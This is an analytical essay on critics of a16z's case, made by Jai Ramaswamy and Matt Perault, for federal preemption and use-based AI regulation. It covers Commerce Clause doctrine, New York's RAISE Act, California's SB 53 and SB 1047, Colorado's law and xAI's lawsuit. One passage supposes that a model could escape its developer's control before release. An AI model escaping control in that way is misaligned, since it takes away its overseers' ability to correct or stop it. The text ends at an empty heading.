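# Critics of Jai Ramaswamy's and a16z's arguments for federal preemption and use-based AI regulation

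## What Ramaswamy and a16z argue, and which state laws are in dispute

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence, so the states have written most of the rules. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, wants to change this. Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police only harmful uses of AI within their borders. They also argue that many state AI laws risk violating the Constitution. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay a16z published in September 2025, is their fullest statement of this case.

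### Preemption, and what courts can do without it

Federal preemption occurs when federal law, normally an act of Congress, displaces state law. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and a federal statute within that power overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress may replace state AI rules with national ones, called a federal standard, or remove them without replacing them. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing certain AI laws for a set number of years. a16z supported it, as Perault says in *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded a16z conversation with Ramaswamy and Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas.

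Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not acted. They infer from Congress's commerce power a limit on state laws that burden interstate commerce, called the dormant Commerce Clause. Someone has to sue and convince a judge that the particular law goes too far, for example because its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Congress can displace even a constitutional state law simply because it wants one national rule. As Frazier explains in the conversation, Congress can also permit states to regulate interstate commerce where a court might otherwise stop them.

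So the constitutional case is separate from the case for preemption. Congress could preempt the state laws even if courts upheld them all, and striking down every law that a16z dislikes would not create federal rules. In a 2023 case about pork sales, the Supreme Court narrowed the constitutional doctrine at issue. The essay is nominally about the courts, but much of it concerns the costs and benefits of state laws, which matter as much to members of Congress as to judges.

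### The policy argument

A developer trains a model once, over months and at great cost, and then offers the same model everywhere. Ramaswamy says in the a16z conversation that training models to different standards in different states is not feasible, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for everyone. Frazier compares this to letting California redesign the car engine, when it should stick to speed limits and driving licences. The argument is persuasive against rules that dictate how a developer must train a model, but less so against a duty to publish a safety plan, since a company can write one plan and post it once.

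Perault and Ramaswamy argue that one large state can set the rules for all. Some bills contain no clause limiting them to the state that passes them, so a developer in Washington State who never does business in California could in theory face liability there. Other bills have such a clause but still cover any model deployed in the state. A company could train its model elsewhere, sign no contract with a New York customer, and still fall under New York law because a third party used the model to build a New York service. The problem is worst for open-source developers, who cannot keep a model out of a particular state once they release it for anyone to download. Frazier adds that people in the other 49 states cannot vote out the legislators who wrote the rule.

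In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), used the name "Little Tech" for startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies, and warned that incumbents use regulation to wall off their markets. Perault and Ramaswamy apply the idea to state AI laws, arguing that the cost of compliance falls on startups. A large company has hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while a startup often has no general counsel, and every engineer it moves to compliance is one who is not building the product. The startup also can't easily pass on the cost, because many AI tools are free. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, after which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. The finding is real, but whether it carries over to AI laws depends heavily on which companies each law covers, and several of the laws in dispute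 exempt nearly all companies.

Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that the required paperwork makes AI safer. They argue that a malicious developer could complete every safety protocol, audit and disclosure and still sell something harmful. They also argue that a small team that must assess catastrophic risks may neglect routine problems that affect more people, and that a developer that must list a product's risks but not its benefits may hold back something useful. Technical rules also become outdated, as in a 1998 child safety law that still lists fax as a valid way to give consent. Perault and Ramaswamy say the link between such procedures and safety is unclear, which is a fair challenge to the laws' supporters, but the two cite no study showing that the procedures fail.

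They conclude that states should adopt use-based regulation, which punishes harmful uses of AI, such as fraud or discrimination, and places no duties on how models are built. A fraud statute applies whatever model the fraudster used and doesn't need to be rewritten when the technology changes. Congress would be responsible for development rules, which impose duties such as testing, disclosure and incident reporting on those who build models.

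Ramaswamy and a16z's position combines a claim about who should regulate AI with a claim about what they should regulate. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) argued that Congress should be responsible for laws on the design, construction and performance of AI models, and closed by urging that regulation focus on use rather than development. A strict federal law on model development would fit the first claim but not the second, so an objection to one need not apply to the other.

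a16z concedes a good deal along the way. Perault and Ramaswamy reject the view that states should stay out of AI, and they call state law on fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices "not only appropriate but essential". They approve of a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Perault would have states go on enforcing their consumer protection, criminal, civil rights and antitrust laws. Both men want Congress to legislate, and the firm has published proposals for what it should pass. Frazier, who is on their side, thinks that the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 state AI bills of 2025 were narrow measures of the sort states are entitled to pass. The quarrel is therefore over a small share of state legislation, though that share includes the laws on the most powerful models.

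### The laws in dispute

The essay takes its examples from New York, Colorado and California. They don't include another California law, SB 53, but Frazier raises it in the conversation, and it has since become the model for New York's law.

**New York's RAISE Act**, which Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored, regulates frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The act defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and register with the state. The act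 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Registration opened in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

**California's SB 53**, by State Senator Scott Wiener, has been in force since January 2026 and covers the same class of models, with the same revenue threshold. It too requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

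**Colorado's SB 205**, from 2024, instead placed duties on developers and business users of "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management and impact assessments, to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit went ahead (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the legislature replaced it in May. The new law, SB 26-189, covers software that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and the like. Developers must document the software's intended uses and known limitations. Businesses that use it must notify consumers, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and offer human review on request (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). These duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the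 AI company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

**California's AB 1018** is a pending bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The version in the essay would have required developers of automated decision systems to test them for disparate impacts, submit to third-party audits and disclose the results to businesses using the systems. Bauer-Kahan held the bill over in September 2025, facing more than 70 opponents by LAist's count. It returned in August 2026 in a much narrower form, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). On September 1, GovBuddy's bill tracker page, *AB 1018* (2026), still listed it as awaiting a state Senate vote.

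### Which criticisms of the RAISE Act still apply

Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She made her approval conditional on a rewrite modeled on California's law, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The earlier text is still available in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety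 and education act* (2025), so readers can check the essay against both versions.

| | Text the essay criticised | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) | Counted as frontier models if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million | No separate clause |
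| Release of models | Forbidden if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban, but large developers must register before operating in New York |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Geographic reach | Models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York | Unchanged |

The complaint about the law's reach still applies. A Seattle company is as exposed as before if someone else deploys its model in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy also objected that the old threshold counted training costs from anywhere in the country, and the new one counts revenue from anywhere.

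The Little Tech complaint was weak even against the original RAISE Act, whose duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. A small firm that distilled one model covered by the $5 million distillation clause and did nothing else would still have fallen far short of that threshold. Under the amended act, frontier developers with less revenue must publish a short notice about each new model and report critical incidents, but the clause on civil penalties for breaking those duties names only the large developers. The remaining worry is indirect: makers of open-source models might stop releasing them, and startups would lose a cheap foundation to build on. The complaint fits Colorado's new law better. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it applies to organisations of any size. But that law is also much closer than the RAISE Act to the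 use-based regulation that a16z favours.

Perault and Ramaswamy were most worried that a plaintiff in New York could stop a developer in another state from releasing an open-source model. The old text allowed an injunction, but only the state attorney general could ask for one. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases, so most of this objection no longer applies.

The complaint about paperwork is stronger now than when the essay was published. The essay says that the RAISE Act contains not "a single provision that strengthens protections" against unsafe or harmful use of AI. That was wrong at the time, because the text then required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and forbade unreasonably dangerous releases. Both provisions are now gone, and the act relies on documents and incident reports, much as a16z described it. The attorney general can still seek penalties from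 a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes that framework and chooses its risk thresholds, so a careless company could presumably write an undemanding one.

New York's and California's rules now conflict less because they require much the same things, and New York may accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of its own. But New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the two states' rules could diverge again.

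Critics of a16z's position dispute different parts of it. Legal scholars mostly challenge the constitutional claim. State legislators object to waiting for a Congress that has not acted, and state attorneys general object to losing laws they would enforce. AI safety advocates argue that punishing harmful uses comes too late when the harm is a catastrophe. Many of these critics are responding to the firm, Trump's executive order or preemption in general, and do not mention Ramaswamy.

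## Whether the Constitution already limits these state laws

Courts draw three rules from the dormant Commerce Clause, and a state law can fail under any of them. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favour its own. It may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" relative to the law's local benefits. And it may not control conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders (the extraterritoriality rule). Perault and Ramaswamy accept that the first rule matters little here, because few state AI bills openly discriminate against out-of-state developers. They rely on the other two, both of which the Supreme Court narrowed in 2023.

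### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, purely to benefit its own growers, and the Court struck the requirement down. Perault and Ramaswamy note that courts historically used Pike balancing against laws that hampered transport, such as those requiring particular safety features on trucks and trains passing through the state.

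In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs "confined in a cruel manner", wherever the pigs were raised. Perault and Ramaswamy cite the cost estimates that concerned the dissenting justices, an increase of 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* describes the rule the producers wanted as an "almost per se" rule, under which a law could be struck down for its practical effects even if it didn't discriminate against anyone. The Court rejected that rule and left the law in place. Farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, raise only some of them that way, or stop selling in California.

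Both sides of the AI argument overstate what this ruling shows. Perault and Ramaswamy write that four dissenting justices "would have invalidated" the law. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues instead wanted to send the case back so that a lower court could decide whether the producers had stated a claim. The lower courts had dismissed the suit before hearing evidence.

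Perault and Ramaswamy understate their own case in one respect. They report that a majority found the burden on commerce insufficient, but only four justices joined that part of Justice Gorsuch's opinion. Five justices, Justice Barrett and the four dissenters, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Barrett voted against the producers because she thought courts could not weigh economic costs against Californians' moral objection to the farming.

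Critics argue that state laws "generally do not violate the dormant commerce clause" unless they purposefully discriminate. The word "generally" allows for exceptions. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rejects Dormant Commerce Clause Challenge to California Restrictions*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Court accepted that a law treating everyone alike can still fail Pike balancing. Six justices wanted to keep the test. A court could therefore strike down a state AI law that is even-handed, though challengers would find it hard to win.

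### The RAISE Act under Pike

The critics' version comes from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Bullock (2025) wrote *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* in response to a leaked draft of President Trump's order. Bullock presumed that the draft had borrowed a16z's argument, and called that argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws the draft named. Bullock then tested it on New York's RAISE Act, which is also Perault and Ramaswamy's main example. All three were writing before New York rewrote the act.

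The New York act does not discriminate against out-of-state developers, and Bullock thinks this nearly settles the constitutional question after *Ross*. A law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would probably be unconstitutional. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that large in-state companies may lobby for rules that keep out challengers from elsewhere, but they give no example from New York.

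Perault and Ramaswamy count both startups' compliance costs and the distraction from routine safety problems as part of the burden. They take the idea of counting non-financial costs from Roberts, who worried that the pork law might harm the pigs. They give no figure for the RAISE Act. Their only dollar estimate for a state AI bill is for California's AB 1018, which legislative staff thought might cost the state's own local agencies "hundreds of millions of dollars annually". That estimate doesn't measure the cost to interstate commerce. The pork producers lost their case even though they gave the court a national estimate of up to $348 million.

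Bullock (2025) offers no estimate either, but in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* describes California's SB 53 as requiring the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. New York has since modelled the RAISE Act on SB 53, so if Bullock is right, the added burden is small.

The sharpest disagreement is over the act's safety benefit. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that benefit and want judges to doubt it too, rather than take the sponsors' word for it. Bullock answers that this is "a policy judgment" that New York's legislature rejected by an overwhelming majority. Bullock also points out that the Court in *Pike* expressly distinguished safety laws from the melon rule it was reviewing.

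Bullock has the stronger argument. The Pike test refers to "putative" benefits, which suggests that courts should give some weight to a plausible purpose, and a judge who required proof that a safety law's procedures work would strike down many such laws. Still, Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a balancing test requires courts to weigh the benefits as well as the burdens. If courts always deferred to the legislature about benefits, they could almost never use Pike balancing to strike down a law labeled as a safety measure.

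Perault and Ramaswamy's best argument is that the pork producers could leave California's market or raise their prices, whereas a developer can't reliably keep a model out of New York and has no price to raise on a free product. They concede that a judge might call free access a company's "favored" way of doing business, which *Ross* does not protect. They could make more of another difference. The justices who rejected the pork producers' claim thought that out-of-state consumers were unlikely to "have to pick up the tab" for California's rules, but a developer with a single national price would spread New York's costs over all its customers in the country. However, the large companies that bear the amended act's main duties can presumably afford to write a safety framework without raising subscription prices.

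### Can a developer tailor a model to one state?

Perault and Ramaswamy's claim about escape depends on technology as well as law, and *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* disputes the technological premise. The essay, from Harvard Law Review's blog, is aimed at Trump's order, not at a16z. In *Pataki*, a case from the early internet, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers had no way to tell New York readers from anyone else. To obey the law, they would have had to change what the whole country saw. Companies can now avoid this by using geolocation, identity checks and features they can switch on or off by region. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court acknowledged how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That was a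 free speech case, so its bearing on the Commerce Clause is the essay's inference, though a reasonable one.

The inference works well for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, because the company can block users in New York or show them an extra notice without changing anything for users in Ohio. It fails for open models, because geolocation on the original website does not affect downloaded copies. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a licence forbidding use in New York would be trivially easy to ignore.

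Duties that apply to a whole model are a harder case for both sides. A developer can't test a model or publish a safety plan for New York alone, because the model has no separate New York part. But the developer need only do that work once, unless two states' requirements are incompatible. A duty to change how the model behaves is harder to defend. The original RAISE Act's ban on risky releases was roughly such a duty, and so, on its opponents' reading, was Colorado's SB 205. a16z's constitutional argument was strongest against these two measures, which the states have since abandoned.

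### Conduct outside the state

Open models are also a16z's best example of extraterritoriality, the third rule. *Ross* rejected the idea that effects in other states are enough to invalidate a law, but a footnote distinguished laws that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". Some commentators think extraterritoriality is now only a factor in Pike balancing, but some courts still apply it as a separate rule.

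Perault and Ramaswamy rely mainly on a 2025 decision of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. By their account, Minnesota had regulated the price at which manufacturers sold certain insulin products to wholesalers if a Minnesotan eventually acquired the drug, and the court found the law unconstitutional because it controlled the prices of sales made elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act has a similar reach, since it can apply to a company whose product enters the state through a sale made elsewhere. But a duty to publish a document does not set the terms of a sale, as a price cap does, and the Eighth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in New York, Colorado or California.

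In 2026, Kevin Frazier, the Texas fellow who largely agrees with a16z, proposed an "obstruction doctrine" that tries to build the constitutional case outside the narrowed dormant Commerce Clause. Since he looked for another argument, he presumably has some doubts about the one based on that clause.

### The executive order and the task force

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It displaced no state law, because a president can't do that alone. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, partly on the ground that their laws burden interstate commerce. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. Bullock only presumes that the commerce argument came from a16z, but a16z had published it three months before the order. The leaked draft criticized both Colorado's law and SB 53, but the signed order named only Colorado's.

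By December Bullock had changed "legally meritless" to "legally dubious", but the analysis was the same. Bullock also wrote that any company seriously burdened by a state law could sue without the government's help, and that so far as Bullock knew, none had yet challenged the best-known AI laws.

The Harvard Law Review essay goes further and questions whether the Department may bring such suits at all. It argues that the Department must rely on a federal statute when it sues, because the power to litigate does not include the power to make law, and Congress has passed no general AI law. On this view, a developer could bring a Commerce Clause claim against New York, but the Department could not sue simply because the administration wants a national market.

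### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, the developer of the Grok model, sued over Colorado's SB 205 on April 9, 2026. Its complaint (xAI, 2026) challenged the law on free speech, due process and equal protection grounds, and two of its six counts were based on the Commerce Clause.

The extraterritoriality count relies on a hypothetical in which a healthcare company with no Colorado office licenses Grok and uses it in a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting one of its clinics in another state. SB 205 protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI could face liability for a decision made outside Colorado with a model built in California. The example shows that the law was loosely drafted. But the law covered only developers "doing business in this state", and xAI does business there, so it is not obviously one of those with "no connection to the State" that the *Ross* footnote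 describes.

The Pike count follows a16z's outline. xAI says it would have to alter its products nationwide and perhaps retrain Grok. It calls the law's benefit speculative, since the legislature made no findings that AI was causing discrimination and civil rights law already forbids it. xAI doesn't quantify the burden. It quotes White House statements about the AI race. It also quotes the defendant, Colorado attorney general Phil Weiser, who had called the bill "really problematic". xAI's most useful authority may be a 1999 decision by the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Colorado, which held that the internet needs a cohesive national scheme of regulation. The Harvard essay would call that reasoning obsolete, but a trial judge in Denver can't dismiss a Tenth Circuit decision so easily.

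The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit on April 24, in what Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation. Its announcement, Justice Department (2026), alleges that SB 205 violated equal protection by making companies guard against unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was not the theory in Trump's order, and it also avoided the Harvard essay's objection. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the judge let the Department join under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the United States a right to join equal protection cases of general public importance. Whether the Department could sue a state over the Commerce Clause alone remains untested.

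No court has ruled on xAI's Commerce Clause claims. Colorado agreed to the April order that suspended enforcement, and the order did not address the merits. It covers any replacement law passed in the same session and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has not yet requested. xAI's deadline to request one is 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on draft rules for October 26, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. As of mid-November, the only new item on the docket was a lawyer's withdrawal.

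The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement law drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, which could make some or all of its claims moot. xAI would then have to argue that requiring notices, explanations and human review burdens interstate commerce too much, which is a much less promising case.

xAI's next suit left the theory out. In July 2026 it challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of people, and according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* it pleaded only the First Amendment. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where the drug-price ruling ought to have made a Commerce Clause claim most attractive. The judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and xAI has appealed. One company's pleading in one case proves little, but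 it hardly suggests that litigants regard the Commerce Clause as their best weapon.

### a16z's later position

Five days after xAI sued Colorado, a16z published a second essay on the subject, *The Evidence Gap*. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that Pike balancing requires judges to compare costs with benefits, and that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". In *Pike* itself, the Court called Arizona's interest "minimal" without any method for measuring costs or benefits. It is also unclear whether a cost of $2, $3 or $4 for every $1 of benefit would be "clearly excessive". As a result, they say, courts may uphold bad laws and strike down good ones.

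They propose ways to supply the missing evidence. Each state AI bill would include a statement of its expected burdens, its expected benefits and the alternatives that legislators rejected. Reviews would follow every six to twelve months. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, and the White House's regulatory review office would analyse state laws that the attorney general or the commerce secretary had flagged. Judges would get training in cost-benefit analysis and perhaps help from expert fellows.

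This is a substantial concession. In September 2025, Ramaswamy and Perault had written that many state AI laws impose costs that "far outweigh local benefits", but by April 2026 they were saying that the evidence for such comparisons rarely exists. The lack of evidence also hurts a16z's side more, because a challenger has to show that a law's burden is clearly excessive, and a judge with no data should normally leave the law in place. Ramaswamy and Perault still disagree with Bullock about the remedy, since they would equip judges to weigh costs and benefits, while Bullock would leave that to legislators.

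Better data would not answer every objection to Pike balancing. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, cites Justice Scalia's 1988 complaint that it was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Measuring both more precisely would not make them comparable. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge the difficulty and reply that federal agencies have compared unlike costs and benefits for decades. Perhaps the approach would work better for AI than for pork, because deaths and property damage are easier to count than the moral disgust on which Barrett's vote in the *Ross* case depended. But agencies answer to elected officials in a way that federal judges do not, and part of the new evidence would come from the White House while its own Justice Department was suing the states.

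The proposed statement for each bill would also suit some laws better than others. It would include the "baseline incidence" of the harm, meaning how often it happens now. A legislature could give that figure for fraud or hiring discrimination, but for the catastrophes that the RAISE Act addresses, the accurate figure would be zero. A judge who relied on it would find no benefit to weigh, no matter how much the act reduced the risk.

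## Whether states should be confined to harmful uses, and whether Congress should act without a federal standard

Use-based regulation works best when a harm is common, the culprit is easy to find and a court can repair most of the damage afterwards. Fraud and hiring discrimination roughly meet these conditions, but catastrophes don't, which is the main reason safety advocates want duties on developers as well.

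If someone uses a model to help make a pathogen that kills thousands of people, laws against murder and bioweapons already apply. But prosecutors have to identify the culprit, who may be abroad or dead, and no culprit could pay for the damage. The developer is easier to find but may not be able to pay either, and a company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to guard against far larger losses. The developer was also probably the only one able to test the model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

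Some risks arise without any harmful use. For example, a model could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company had used it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that legal development work could create serious risks to public safety, and that whistleblower laws should therefore protect employees who report such risks even when nobody has broken a law. a16z's scheme would have a similar gap if states could punish only harmful uses and Congress passed nothing on development.

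### The letters over SB 1047

Ramaswamy argued about this with Scott Wiener in 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill tougher than SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to evaluate the models' safety before release and to be able to shut down any model still in their possession. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. Both a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it.

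On July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused both firms of misrepresenting the bill. Wiener pointed out that the large labs had already promised the White House to do the testing it would require. He wanted to make that testing law because a promise can lapse when a company changes its leaders or comes under competitive pressure. He added that neither firm had offered a "realistic alternative" for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

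Ramaswamy replied on August 2 in a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter that already contains the Commerce Clause argument. Ramaswamy wrote that federal law already makes it a crime to create bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that a bill targeting the technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct" adds little. This doesn't really answer Wiener, who wanted to prevent such crimes.

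Ramaswamy's objections to the bill's details were stronger. The bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harm a model might cause and whether their precautions might fall short. Wiener had written that perjury means knowingly lying, so nobody would go to prison for an honest mistake. Ramaswamy accepted that this was "generally correct" but predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. The letter cites research on financial reporting in which, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. That is some evidence for a16z's doubts about paperwork, although a regulator reading a handful of safety reports is in a somewhat different position from those analysts.

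Wiener's defense of SB 1047 as narrow also weakened its contrast with use-based regulation. Wiener said the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. On that reading, the bill would have punished developers only after a catastrophe, though Ramaswamy read it as also allowing a court to order a model's shutdown. Still, a developer that expects a court to examine its testing has a reason to test, which a law aimed only at the model's users doesn't provide.

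Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations." In 2025 he introduced SB 53, which concentrates on disclosure. In an interview about that bill, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he responded to a16z's Commerce Clause essay and similar calls to leave AI regulation to the federal government, which he had little faith would act.

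### Whether disclosure makes models safer

Perault and Ramaswamy quote a press release promising that Alex Bores's RAISE Act would protect against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm". They doubt that it would, because the act relies on procedures that even a malicious developer could complete.

Bullock supports the state laws but gives an example that helps a16z. Elon Musk often warns about the existential risks of superintelligence, but his company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, but the developer pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to give developers the least trouble.

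Bullock's remedy is a federal agency that sets minimum standards for the documents and licenses the auditors. So the weakness a16z identifies is real, but it supports stronger rules at least as well as it supports having none. The malicious developer is also a poor test, because Wiener was worried about ordinary companies that cut back on testing when a rival is about to release something. Such a company might behave better if it had to publish its commitments and report its failures, but the evidence for this is thin too, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

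### Which developers the thresholds catch

Wiener insisted that SB 1047 covered "only large labs, not startups", because a model had to cost over $100 million to train and use at least 10²⁶ computing operations. a16z replied that even early-stage startups routinely spend that much on training. But Ramaswamy's evidence was that many startups had raised more than $100 million, not that they had spent it on training one model. The letter also counts three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, or further training, of a model the bill already covered, but the three models had passed it in their total training. Ramaswamy objected more convincingly that the bill set no threshold for some modified copies of a covered model, which might have caught startups building on open models.

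Ramaswamy also called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, since the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, which would put them below SB 53's threshold. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so some of these models may still exceed it if Anthropic's figure leaves any of that out.

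If Kaplan's statement is accurate, though, California's duties for each new frontier model don't apply to most of Anthropic's recent releases. The company itself is still subject to the law if it has trained even one model above the computing threshold. Ramaswamy was right that such thresholds are arbitrary, but so far they seem more likely to exempt large companies from some duties than to impose duties on small ones.

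### Preemption with nothing in its place

The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have covered much more than frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a ban on enforcing state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. The proposed length was ten years, later reduced to five. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

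Perault had suggested a pause that February, saying it would let researchers gather data on the costs and benefits of AI and of regulating it, and that states could legislate once it ended. But researchers can't learn much about the effects of laws that no state may enforce. The moratorium also fitted badly with a16z's own division of labour, since it would have blocked AI-specific laws on harmful uses as well as development rules. States could have kept enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, but New York probably couldn't have enforced a proposal that Perault and Ramaswamy approve of, on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

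State attorneys general made a similar complaint to Congress. In May 2025, 40 of them, from both parties, signed a letter against the moratorium. They named state laws on AI-generated explicit images, deepfakes that mislead voters and consumers, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls, and objected that the bill offered nothing to replace them. Republican leaders in Congress tried again that autumn to pass preemption through the annual defense bill. In November, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose this, citing scams and chatbots' harmful conversations with children, and arguing that states can respond faster to a changing technology. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against preemption written by Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, according to The Daily Upside. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill in December. These letters opposed preemption in general,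 not Ramaswamy's version of it.

The historical record mostly supports the critics. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of federal decisions about new technologies and found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. When food companies sought relief from differing state rules on nutrition labels, Congress wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them. Even when Congress overrode Vermont's rule on labelling genetically modified food, which many experts thought misguided, it put a weaker federal rule in its place.

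The best counterexample is the airline deregulation law of 1978, which reduced federal regulation and also barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Supporters of a moratorium could argue for treating AI the same way. But AI has no federal safety regulator, whereas Congress had created one for aviation twenty years before the 1978 law, so passengers didn't lose their protection from crashes.

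Fu and Phillips-Robins support the critics only in part. Much like a16z, they think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because developers sell the same models nationwide and the federal government has the expertise on national security. They also warn a16z's side that a single federal regulator can slow an industry down, as critics of the Food and Drug Administration say it does.

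Whether Congress may legally preempt state laws without replacing them is less clear. In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Farlow writes that the Constitution clearly gave Congress the power to impose the moratorium. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress can't bar states from legislating unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, appellate lawyer Allon Kedem told Perault that there must be some federal law for state law to conflict with, but that it needn't match the state rules topic by topic. If Kedem is right, Congress could displace state safety laws with a statute that has few requirements of its own, so critics have good reason to look closely at what any proposed federal standard contains.

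### What a16z would have Congress require

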